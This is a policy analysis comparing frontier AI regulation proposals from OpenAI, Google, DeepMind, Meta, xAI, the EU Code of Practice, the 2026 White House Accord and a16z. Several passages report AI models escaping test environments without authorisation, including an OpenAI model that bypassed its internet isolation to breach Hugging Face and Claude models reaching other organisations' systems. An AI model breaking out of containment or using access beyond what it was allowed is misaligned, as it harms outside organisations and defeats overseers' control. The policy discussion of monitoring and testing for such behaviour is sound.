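The blueprint does not define "severe risk", although its evaluation and whistleblowing duties both rely on the term. Khan raises the same problem with "critical safety incident" and points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the government still had not settled how to define an incident that companies must report.

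This problem looks easier to fix than Khan suggests. Congress could take both definitions from the state laws that OpenAI wants it to build on. But it could not borrow a way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, because no accepted method exists. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop a method for self-improvement with help from developers, who would also supply many of the measurements. Khan regards this role as the most lasting source of influence in the plan, since whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. In her markup, she proposes publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them, and giving CAISI the final say.

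Auditors are scarce too, and each developer would choose and pay its own. Khan questions whether a private auditing industry is necessary when there are only about five frontier developers. Certified private assessors make sense when the government has too many products to inspect, but government staff could audit so few developers themselves, perhaps sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest. Auditors would also check only whether a company had followed its own framework, not whether it had left something important out of a public report by calling it a trade secret.

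#### Preemption and its timing

OpenAI wants Congress to preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. OpenAI (2026) repeated this condition in its policy agenda the next day. States could still regulate matters such as child safety and electricity. Compared with 2025, this is a concession, because developers would have to accept federal duties in exchange for relief from state ones.

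Khan's main worry is that Congress can preempt state law on the day a bill takes effect, while CAISI might need years to develop its tests and certify assessors. In the meantime, developers could be free of SB 53 without yet facing a working federal regime. OpenAI's condition would prevent this gap if "in place" means that CAISI is evaluating models, since state law would survive until then, but not if it means only that Congress has passed the law. A bill could settle the question in one sentence by delaying preemption until CAISI completes its first evaluations.

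#### Liability

In the blueprint, OpenAI accepts that the law should "preserve accountability for severe harms" and should not provide "blanket safe harbors". This is a clear change from both of its 2025 submissions, which asked for liability protections for companies that cooperated with the government. The word "blanket" leaves room for narrower protections, but OpenAI does not describe any.

Khan calls this a stance, not a standard. A court would need to know how careful a developer has to be, who may sue, and whether following the federal rules is a complete defence or only evidence of care. These details matter more in OpenAI's plan than in Anthropic's, because OpenAI's relies on liability to deter the reckless releases that CAISI cannot stop.

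The Illinois law, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported, does not fill this gap. Politico described the state laws that OpenAI favours as adding little new liability for catastrophic harm. A federal law modelled on them would leave injured people to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability claims, without specifying how courts should apply those claims to frontier models.

### The September post

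On 9 September 2026, Lehane urged Congress to enact "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" before it adjourned. The rules would cover only the handful of well-funded laboratories with the most capable systems, leaving out startups and researchers far from the frontier. He also opposed using frontier safety rules to restrict open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

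The June blueprint had already proposed mandatory rules, but Lehane added that governments should agree on shared safety standards for "when and how development should slow or stop". If developers could not meet the standards without slowing the growth of capabilities, he wrote, safety should come first. His proposal goes beyond the deployment decisions that occupy most of the blueprint to cover the training of new models, where Anthropic's proposed remedies are weakest.

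The September post changes what OpenAI wants a standard to cover, but Lehane did not propose letting any agency order a halt. He cited the blueprint as the path to a federal law and did not withdraw its rule that CAISI may not block a release. The firmest commitment to stop is OpenAI's own promise to slow or halt work on systems it cannot adequately safeguard.

Its proposals on monitoring are more concrete. Lehane wanted the law to require developers to watch for models that pursue goals against human intent, and to show that their safeguards work. He also wanted a company to notify the victim promptly if one of its models breaches another organisation's security during development or testing and gains access to protected systems or information. This is a useful extension of the blueprint's incident reports, which had covered only deployed models, because an accident inside a laboratory can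 harm outsiders before the model has any customers.

Lehane announced support for four more California bills on the same day:

- SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency.
- SB 1119 would require age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children and teenagers use.
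- AB 1864 would make sellers of synthetic DNA, and makers of the machines that produce it, follow federal screening standards.

He admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills in the past and had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities", but did not say which. All four bills had already passed the legislature, so the endorsements could influence only whether Newsom signed them. Endorsing SB 813 was also in tension with Lehane's warning in July against states taking on technical reviews. He addressed this by writing that OpenAI still preferred federal assessments but that California could help build the system until Congress acted. He also backed independent audits in a Massachusetts bill and added that harmonising state laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place".

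*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported on 14 September that OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. The next day, Lehane endorsed the audit requirement in the House's FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the company's first support for a federal mandate of that kind. The blueprint had already called for such a mandate in June, but OpenAI was now backing one in an actual bill, though it supported only parts of that bill.

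### Shared limits on capability

Later that month, OpenAI called for international standards under American leadership, with common measurements and incident reporting, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the more specific suggestion of common ceilings that developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached certain milestones. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that he proposed perplexity as a shared measure.

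Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the piece of text that comes next at position i, its perplexity over N pieces is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Because lower scores mean better prediction, a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

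Developers can measure perplexity during training, so a limit could take effect before a model is finished. But perplexity is an unreliable guide to danger, because the score depends on the test text and later training can make a model better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Pachocki allowed for other measures. He did not propose an initial limit or a starting date, according to a Chinese-language account of Bloomberg's reporting, 凤凰网's *OpenAI主动提议给AI发展“限速”，警告2027年AI或开始自我加速* (2026). He warned that AI could begin to speed up its own development as early as 2027, which would leave little time to agree on a limit or a date.

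Altman praised the proposal, and on 30 November he and Brockman signed OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The criticism is fair where the limits have no numbers, but the second principle would still be a substantial change if it became law. The blueprint lets a developer proceed even when CAISI finds its safeguards inadequate, whereas the November principle would require the developer to show that they were adequate first.

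But Pachocki's ceilings rely on developers' promises, and competitors who agree to hold back their products may violate antitrust law. OpenAI had asked in June for legal certainty that developers could collaborate on safety. Khan read this as a request for an antitrust exemption and warned that companies could use the collaboration to coordinate release norms and capability thresholds, which would weaken competition and make it harder for newcomers to enter. If Congress wrote the ceilings into law, developers would not need to negotiate them with one another. Someone would still have to enforce them, though, and the blueprint would not let CAISI stop a release.

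## Where Google, Meta, xAI and other developers stand

Google also published a detailed plan for federal regulation in June 2026. Three weeks later, Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, proposed something stricter. Meta has written a good deal about open-weight models but little about who should test them. xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia have published even less about frontier rules, so what they have signed is often the best evidence of what they would accept.

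### Google's industry-funded regulator

In March 2025, Google mostly wanted protection from regulation. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), submitted for the White House's planned AI strategy, Google complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to AI's risks and too little to the costs of misguided rules. It wanted Congress to preempt state laws on frontier models, and it wanted government to regulate particular applications through each sector's existing rules. It also opposed making developers responsible for "misuse by customers or end users" and forcing them to disclose trade secrets, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy*.

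Google's best argument was that risk depends on context. Autocorrect is harmless in a text message, while an AI tool in an emergency room can kill someone, and a health regulator understands emergency rooms better than an AI regulator would. But this argument works poorly for the dangers that the state laws target. A model that can help build a weapon is dangerous before it is used in any sector, and no existing regulator is responsible for it.

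By June 2026, Google had accepted that frontier models need their own regulator. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, a private body that AI companies would fund and a federal agency would oversee. The FARO is modeled partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under Securities and Exchange Commission supervision. Google argues that a FARO could pay market salaries and keep up with the technology better than a traditional bureaucracy. This is an advantage over OpenAI's plan, under which a model could be released untested if CAISI was short of staff.

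Each developer would publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a materially new model, it would attest to the FARO that it had followed its published framework and tested the model appropriately. An independent auditor would check its procedures once a year. Audits of the models themselves would begin after the FARO had adopted technical standards. Google also proposes that developers give the government early access to models that advance the state of the art in sensitive areas of national security.

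The plan is narrower than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Google would define a frontier model by its ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which leaves out models that escape human control. Audit reports would go to the FARO in confidence, after the company had a chance to fix any problems. Google wants to protect security findings and intellectual property, but Illinois does this by having companies publish a summary and a redacted copy. The paper says nothing specific about liability or open-weight models.

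It is also unclear how much of this would be compulsory. Google says FINRA and similar bodies enforce binding rules on their members, and it wants the FARO to enforce standards too. But Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called the audits "voluntary" when he introduced the paper (Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*). If he meant companies could decline them, Google was asking for less than Illinois's legislature had already passed.

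Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, objects that the regulated companies would fund the regulator, supply much of its knowledge and sit on its board. He is also uneasy that Google wants the board to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race", since a regulator must be able to delay a release when the evidence is incomplete. He proposes fairly modest remedies: a public-interest majority on the board, funding required by law, public summaries of audits, and limits on staff moving between the FARO and the companies.

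### Hassabis's compulsory test

Hassabis's proposal of 14 July 2026 addresses part of that criticism. He also wants a body modelled on FINRA and funded mostly by industry, but independent members would hold a majority on its board, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The body would test models itself, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories.

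In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis describes a process in which developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Assessors would test the models' capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk areas, and look for deception and attempts to bypass safeguards. They would update the tests perhaps every quarter. The body would eventually write tests that developers had not seen, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass it before they could be deployed in the United States.

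Requiring a model to pass before release is a form of blocking power, and is closer to aircraft certification than Anthropic's framework is. Hassabis also says the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger were serious enough. But he doesn't say who would decide whether the tests were good enough to become compulsory, or what score would count as a pass. Until someone settled both questions, a developer could decline to take part.

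The two Google plans would treat the hacking model from the earlier examples differently. Training that model took 5 × 10^25 operations, half of Google's suggested temporary threshold of 10^26, so Google's plan would not cover it at first. Hassabis would base the threshold on benchmark performance, and a model that can break into corporate networks unaided would probably meet it. In the compulsory phase, the model could not be sold in the United States if it failed.

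By July, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei were all willing to let outsiders examine their models under national rules. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reported that all three wanted independent testing before release and a body that could restrict access to dangerous models. This overstates the detailed plans their companies had published. OpenAI's June blueprint would not let CAISI restrict anything, and Anthropic's framework does not guarantee that the outside evaluation comes before release.

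### Meta and open-weight models

Meta's main concern has been its freedom to release open-weight models. Meta (2024) told the Commerce Department that openness leads to "better, safer products, faster innovation, and a larger market". A year later, Meyer (2025) noted in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that Meta, unlike its peers, had not publicised its proposal for the White House's AI strategy. Meta did give a copy to a newsletter. According to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, most of the proposal defended open models, which Meta called "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China", and Meta worried that the administration might restrict their release.

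The safety case for openness is stronger than Meta's critics sometimes admit. Outside researchers can study an open model's parameters directly, without the developer's permission, and publish whatever they find. A hospital can run the model on its own computers and keep its patients' records there. The argument about China also has some merit, since developers who cannot get a good American model for free may build on a Chinese one.

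Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. When the government ordered restrictions on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic could comply because the model ran on computers that it controlled. If people had already downloaded the parameters, the order would have done very little. Users can also remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Testing before release therefore matters more for open models than for closed ones, and the power to block an open model is useful only if the government can use it before the model is published.

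Other developers disagree about how safety rules should treat open models. Hassabis would put open and closed frontier models through the same test, though he would give open-source representatives seats on the board. Lehane, for OpenAI, opposed using frontier safety rules to restrict open-weight models at all. Meta has moved slightly towards Hassabis's position. In July 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly. He accepted that some models may be too dangerous to release this way, but he left Meta to decide which ones.

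Meta has published little about audits, government testing or liability, although it has spent heavily on state elections. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and by late 2026 the main evidence of what it would accept was its signature on the White House accord described below.

### xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia

xAI's position mostly has to be pieced together from Musk's remarks and the company's legal choices. Musk thought California should probably pass SB 1047, yet xAI sued the state in December 2025 over a different law, AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. It argued that the law would force it to give away trade secrets.

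These positions are compatible, because a company can reasonably want a rule against helping people build weapons, which is meant to prevent a catastrophe, without wanting a rule about training data, which mostly helps copyright holders and competitors. xAI has not explained in any detail what the first kind of rule should require, who should enforce it, or who should pay if a model causes harm.

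Microsoft went further than any of these companies in May 2023, when its president, Brad Smith, proposed that government license the most capable models and the data centres that run them. In July 2026, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, endorsed Hassabis's plan, Fortune (2026) reported. Nadella called it "important", according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Microsoft is therefore on record as favouring outside tests that could become compulsory. The argument for such tests is that the public would learn more from a shared test than from each company's report on its own products. But praising another company's essay commits Microsoft to very little, and it has not published a comparable plan.

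Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models. It has said much more about government control of its chips than about developers' duties. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued against building "kill switches" into them, because hackers could exploit any switch that a government could use. This security argument is serious, and it also bears on frontier regulation, since remote control of chips would be one way to enforce a halt to a training run, which none of the developers' plans clearly provides for.

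### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice makes these companies easier to compare, because the EU presented the same document to all of them. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, and it describes one way for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe to fulfil their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all such companies, and its safety and security chapter is for the few whose models could pose "systemic risk".

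Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still comply with the Act and show the Commission in some other way that it does. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that refuses to sign therefore either disliked the Code's particular terms or wanted room to argue about what the Act requires.

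| Company | EU Code of Practice, summer 2025 | White House Accord, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Signed in full | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed in full | Signed |
| Google | Signed in full | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed in full | Not a signatory |
| Mistral | Signed in full | Not a signatory |
| xAI | Signed the safety and security chapter only | Signed |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |

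Google signed the Code reluctantly. Walker wrote that the Act and the Code could slow down AI in Europe, singling out departures from EU copyright law, delays to approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. xAI praised the safety chapter but called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright terms an overreach. Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, announced on 18 July that the company would not sign. He said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

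A company shouldn't have to sign up to duties that the legislature did not enact, so Kaplan's objection would be fair if the Code did add duties to the law. But Google, Microsoft and OpenAI faced the same uncertainty and signed anyway. Meta could also have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did, so copyright alone does not explain its refusal.

In 2023, while the EU was negotiating the Act, Mistral, a French developer known for its open-weight models, argued that the law should regulate applications and not the models underneath them. That November, France, Germany and Italy took a similar position and proposed codes of conduct for model developers instead of binding duties. The final Act included binding duties but gave open models some exemptions. In July 2025, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other European executives in asking for a two-year delay to parts of the Act.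 Mistral still signed the Code in full that month.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a short document in Washington with six technology executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also signed an order that day telling federal agencies to use "super intelligence", his new official term for AI.

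The signatories agreed that each company should have four layers of control, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also make sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
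2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The clause about hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got from test environments into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and after OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents.

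Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies already had several of the practices in place. She also points out that existing controls do not always work. OpenAI had disclosed in August that a model that breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet. The second and third layers are therefore probably the most useful part of the Accord, because they require people to check the controls, not just have them.

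If an auditor finds that a company's monitoring misses most attempts to evade it, the report goes to the board committee, which is supposed to have the problem fixed. If the directors do nothing, the Accord provides no fine, no regulator to complain to and no duty to tell the public. The committee may also have little independence in a company with a dominant owner. Zuckerberg, for instance, controls most of the votes at Meta, so he has the final say over who its directors are.

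Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The vice president likewise praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The Accord's signatories agreed that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but they set no date or condition for doing so. They promised to carry out the steps whether or not the law required them.

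The people involved also read the document differently. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Huang said that safety "is how trust is earned". Zuckerberg stressed public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

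The Accord is weaker than what Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis had each already asked for, so their signatures reveal little about their positions. Meta's signature is more informative. Meta endorsed independent audits, which it had not campaigned for, but it did so in a document that nobody enforces, a year after refusing to sign a code backed by a regulator. One way to give the promises some force without Congress is through California law, which penalises large developers for breaking their own published frameworks. A company that wrote the four layers into its framework would make them enforceable there.

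### How companies kept earlier promises

The value of the Accord depends on whether companies keep promises that nobody can enforce. The best evidence comes from their earlier commitments to the White House. Seven companies made eight commitments on safety, security and public trust in July 2023, and eight more companies joined that September. The White House (2024) announced a year later that Apple had become the sixteenth. Every company that signed the 2026 Accord except xAI had made these commitments.

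*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. One was whether a company had outsiders attack its models to look for weaknesses, and another was whether it limited staff access to model weights. The researchers searched what each of the 16 companies had published up to the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if they found enough evidence that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

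The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all scored at least 60%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they did, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some commitments also fitted some companies badly, since a firm that trains few models has few weights to protect. The study is therefore better evidence of what the public could check than of what the companies did. But the public's inability to check is a serious weakness, because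 voluntary promises depend mainly on public pressure, and people cannot apply that pressure without knowing whether a company has kept its word.

Some developers were also accused of breaking later promises or were late in keeping them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and others agreed to publish safety frameworks and to be open about their testing. PauseAI (2025), a group that campaigns to halt frontier development, accused Google DeepMind of breaking this agreement by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without the required transparency. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and said it would finish the policy within three months, but took about six.

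Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies that make them, and publicly verifiable. The Accord does better than the 2023 commitments on the first two, because it specifies the bodies each company must set up and its signatories are mostly frontier developers. It does no better on verification, because the auditor reports to the company's own board and the four layers do not require anyone to publish the findings.

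## The investors' case for regulating uses and not development

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disagree about who should test a frontier model and what should happen if it fails, but they would all put special duties on the company that builds it. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) mostly would not, and wants the law to punish people who do harm with AI while leaving model development largely alone. *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (Perault and McCune, 2025) summed this up as regulating "harmful use, not model development". Matt Perault, who heads the firm's AI policy, and Collin McCune, who heads its government affairs, still described its approach that way in 2026.

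### Why a16z wants to regulate use

*a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) told the White House that the law should treat AI as it treats computers. No law dictates how to build a computer, but the law does punish people who use one to hurt somebody.

The developer of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer, cannot know what each customer will do with it. The same model can draft a bank's fraud warning or a fake one. If the developer is liable for both uses, it will probably restrict honest customers along with criminals. The person who misuses the model knows what they are doing, and laws on fraud, civil rights, antitrust and deceptive trade already apply to them. a16z accepts that those laws may have gaps and wants policymakers to find and fill them.

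a16z also doubts that rules on development protect anybody. In its *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, a 2026 conversation with McCune, Perault called many AI bills "paperwork proposals" that demand an audit or an impact assessment. He saw little chance that an impact assessment would stop a fraud, whereas the threat of prosecution might, and other laws at least give the victim some recourse. This is a fair complaint about bills that make companies assess a long list of ordinary harms. It is weaker against the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which deal with catastrophes and leave fraud to other laws.

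Ramaswamy and colleagues say that paperwork is hardest on startups with no lawyer on staff, and that fifty states' sets of paperwork would be worse than one. Perault counted roughly 1,500 state AI bills in the 2026 sessions. The year before, there were more than 1,000, and about 200 became law. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *The Evidence Gap*, argue that a patchwork of state laws favours large platforms, which can afford to navigate it. Andrew Chen, who runs a16z's programme for brand-new startups, adds that founders have neither lobbyists nor time for politics. a16z offers to speak for them, though Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, points out that Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years.

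One of Perault's own examples shows that rules on use can be harsh too. He said an early draft of a Tennessee bill would have made using AI for work that requires a licence, such as law or medicine, a Class A felony, the same grade as first-degree murder. He added that the bill later got much better, but a startup might well have preferred publishing a safety framework to facing the original draft.

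The comparison with computers is also weaker than a16z suggests, because governments regulate how companies design aircraft and test drugs. Passengers and patients cannot spot defects themselves, and penalizing a company afterwards cannot undo a death. Whether a frontier model is more like a computer or an aircraft depends on whether its developer can prevent harms that nobody else can.

### The nine pillars

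a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* gives the fullest list of what the firm wants, under nine "pillars". It came out after Newsom's autumn 2025 veto of a bill restricting children's use of AI.

| Pillar | What a16z asks for | Main effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Harmful uses | Confirm that criminal, civil rights, consumer and antitrust law cover AI; look for gaps; give enforcement agencies more money and expertise | Restates and enforces existing law |
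| 2. Children | Parental consent under 13; parental controls and warnings for teenagers; procedures for users at risk of self-harm | New duties for companies that offer AI services |
| 3. Catastrophic cyber and national security risks | A federal office to test for dangerous capabilities; fewer obstacles to using AI for defence | New work for government, and some deregulation |
| 4. Transparency | Five published facts about each powerful base model | New duty for developers |
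| 5. Federal and state roles | Congress governs model development; states police harmful use | Limits state regulation |
| 6. Talent | Retraining, apprenticeships and AI lessons in schools | Public programmes |
| 7. Infrastructure | A national institute offering startups and researchers computing, data and testing tools; more energy | Public programmes |
| 8. Research | Grants for basic and high-risk research | Public programmes |
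| 9. Government services | A plan in every agency for using AI, with purchasing rules that startups can meet | Public programmes |

a16z goes into most detail on children. For users aged 13 to 17, a company would have to let parents control privacy, content and hours of use. It would also tell the teenager that the system is an AI, is not a licensed professional and is not meant for emergencies. These protections would apply only when the company knows that a user is a minor, so one that never asked might have little to do. California's SB 1119, which OpenAI endorsed in September 2026, would deal with this by requiring age checks for companion chatbots.

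These duties don't fit the firm's slogan well. Parental controls are part of how a company builds its product, and the company has to add them before any child is harmed. a16z therefore accepts preventive rules on products, at least when children are at risk.

The transparency standard covers base models, the general models on which other companies build products. Less powerful ones would be exempt. The developer of a powerful one would have to disclose:

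- who built it;
- when it came out and what period its training data covers;
- what it is for, and what kinds of input and output it handles;
- which languages it supports;
- its licence or terms of service.

a16z compares this to the nutrition label on food. The information would help somebody choosing a model, but none of it is about catastrophic risk. A developer could complete the label without checking whether its model can help with a weapon, whereas SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of such assessments.

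The label matters more when combined with the fifth pillar, under which Congress would take the lead on regulating model development. States would still regulate harmful uses and fields such as insurance and education. If Congress passed both pillars as a16z describes them, the label's five facts could replace the safety frameworks and incident reports that California now requires.

The third pillar is the closest a16z comes to frontier safety regulation. In it, a16z suggests that a technical federal office could test whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and whether they can evade human control. SB 53 also covers these dangers. But a16z does not propose requiring developers to hand over their models for testing, and it does not say what should happen after a bad result. It wants policy to follow "evidence, not headlines", and the office would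 still produce some of that evidence.

a16z's reasoning on cyberattacks is less convincing. It expects AI to let people with minimal skills attack critical infrastructure, yet argues that AI creates no "net-new incremental risk" because defenders get better tools too. The two effects cancel out only if defenders adopt the tools as quickly as attackers do, and a16z itself complains that outdated rules stop banks from adopting them that quickly. It wants to relax those rules and let AI companies share information about criminal misuse without breaking antitrust law.

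### What a16z would refuse

Investors oppose special safety duties for frontier developers, above all any duty that could delay a release, but they do not oppose all rules. Even a16z wants new duties to protect children and a modest disclosure law.

Perault and McCune use the word "licensing" broadly. Perault would call it a licence if developers had to reach a certain score on a CAISI test before releasing a frontier model. He thinks CAISI could write a workable test today, but he expects a small group of companies would eventually shape it in their own favour. McCune has much the same objection to a finance-style self-regulatory organisation, in which the ten biggest laboratories would write the standards and a regulator would approve them. Together, these objections cover Hassabis's compulsory test and Google's industry-funded regulator.

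Perault objects even to voluntary certification if certified companies get protection from lawsuits. If a large company can get certified more easily than a startup, and the protection is valuable, the startup is at a disadvantage whether or not it takes part. This is a good argument, and it counts against OpenAI's 2025 proposals, which offered liability protection to developers that cooperated with the government.

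McCune also criticizes safety frameworks like those in SB 53, which he thinks sound harmless but favor companies with the most lawyers. He is friendlier to CAISI, and described making it permanent as "relatively non-controversial". Perault was open to a scheme in which startups and large companies test their models against a range of affordable benchmarks, so that consumers and government buyers can compare the results. This is fairly close to OpenAI's June blueprint, in which CAISI tests a model but cannot stop its release, though Perault and OpenAI would still disagree about compulsory audits.

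### Fraud, biological weapons and disobedient models

Suppose a man uses a chatbot to write messages that seem to come from a bank, and cheats a pensioner out of $40,000. The case is realistic, since Anthropic has reported misuse of Claude for fraud (Trent, 2026, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*). The man is guilty of fraud whether or not he wrote the messages himself, and the pensioner can sue him. Each request to the chatbot looked like ordinary customer service, so extra duties on the developer during training would have made little difference. a16z's approach works in this case, provided the police can find the man.

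If he lives abroad under a false name, the company that runs the chatbot may be the only party the authorities can reach. It may also be the only one that can see that a single account has written 5,000 such messages. Watching for this is part of running a service, and a16z's distinction between building a model and using one to commit a crime has no obvious place for it.

Existing law can also be inadequate when a company builds a product for a dubious purpose. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, surveys 18 of a16z's investments for the Midas Project, a watchdog group. They include a network of fake accounts that passes off AI-made advertisements as posts by real people, and a platform with thousands of deepfake models, 96% of them targeting identifiable women. Johnston argues that many of the companies knowingly broke the rules or designed products to exploit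 gaps in consumer protection. He is a critic and picked the most notorious cases, so the survey doesn't show how common such companies are in a16z's portfolio. But it suggests that filling the gaps in the law, as a16z says it wants to do, would cost some of its own companies money.

The argument for regulating use is weaker for biological weapons. Making one is already a serious crime, but prosecution comes after people have died, and somebody willing to kill thousands may not fear it. The victims could not recover much in damages from the culprit, and a large enough disaster could bankrupt the developer too. Before releasing a model, the developer can test whether it helps people make these weapons and add safeguards. After an open-weight model is released, nobody can force safeguards onto the copies people have downloaded.

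a16z's best reply is that policy should target marginal risk, meaning what a model adds to what people could already do with textbooks and a search engine. If it adds very little, restricting it buys very little safety. Amodei himself wrote in June only that biological risks "may soon follow", so a16z is entitled to ask for measurements. But somebody has to make those measurements before release, with access to the model, and nothing in the nine pillars obliges a developer to provide that access.

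A model that acts against its developer's intent is an even harder case for a16z's position, because there may be no user to punish. In 2026, AI agents broke out of OpenAI's tests and attacked Hugging Face. No customer had asked them to, and the harm happened before there was a product to misuse. The firm could answer that OpenAI was using the agents when it ran the tests and should be responsible for what they did. That seems right, but a rule that counts a developer's own tests as "use" is in effect a rule on development.

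### Where other investors differ

In 2023, Andreessen rejected voluntary guidelines from Responsible Innovation Labs, a nonprofit. The venture firms that backed the guidelines were willing to ask startups to take precautions while building AI, but a16z did not want even a voluntary commitment. Supporters of the guidelines still may not want the law to require such precautions.

Y Combinator opposed SB 1047 on much the same grounds as a16z. Vinod Khosla disagreed with Andreessen about open-weight models, and in March 2024 publicly asked him whether he would open-source the Manhattan Project. If frontier models are anything like atomic weapons, it makes little sense to wait until somebody misuses one before regulating them. Khosla had invested in OpenAI, which kept its best models closed.

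Reid Hoffman and David Sacks disagreed about Anthropic in October 2025. Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI and crypto czar, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Hoffman, a partner at Greylock, called it "one of the good guys" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Greylock had invested in Anthropic, but Hoffman also praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and criticised unnamed laboratories for disregarding safety. He defended these companies' conduct but did not endorse a particular law.

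Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who used to work at a16z, backed Sacks. He accused safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country".

### The September call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry must improve its models more slowly. Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed within hours, according to Trent. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver so that rivals could coordinate, and that Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators.

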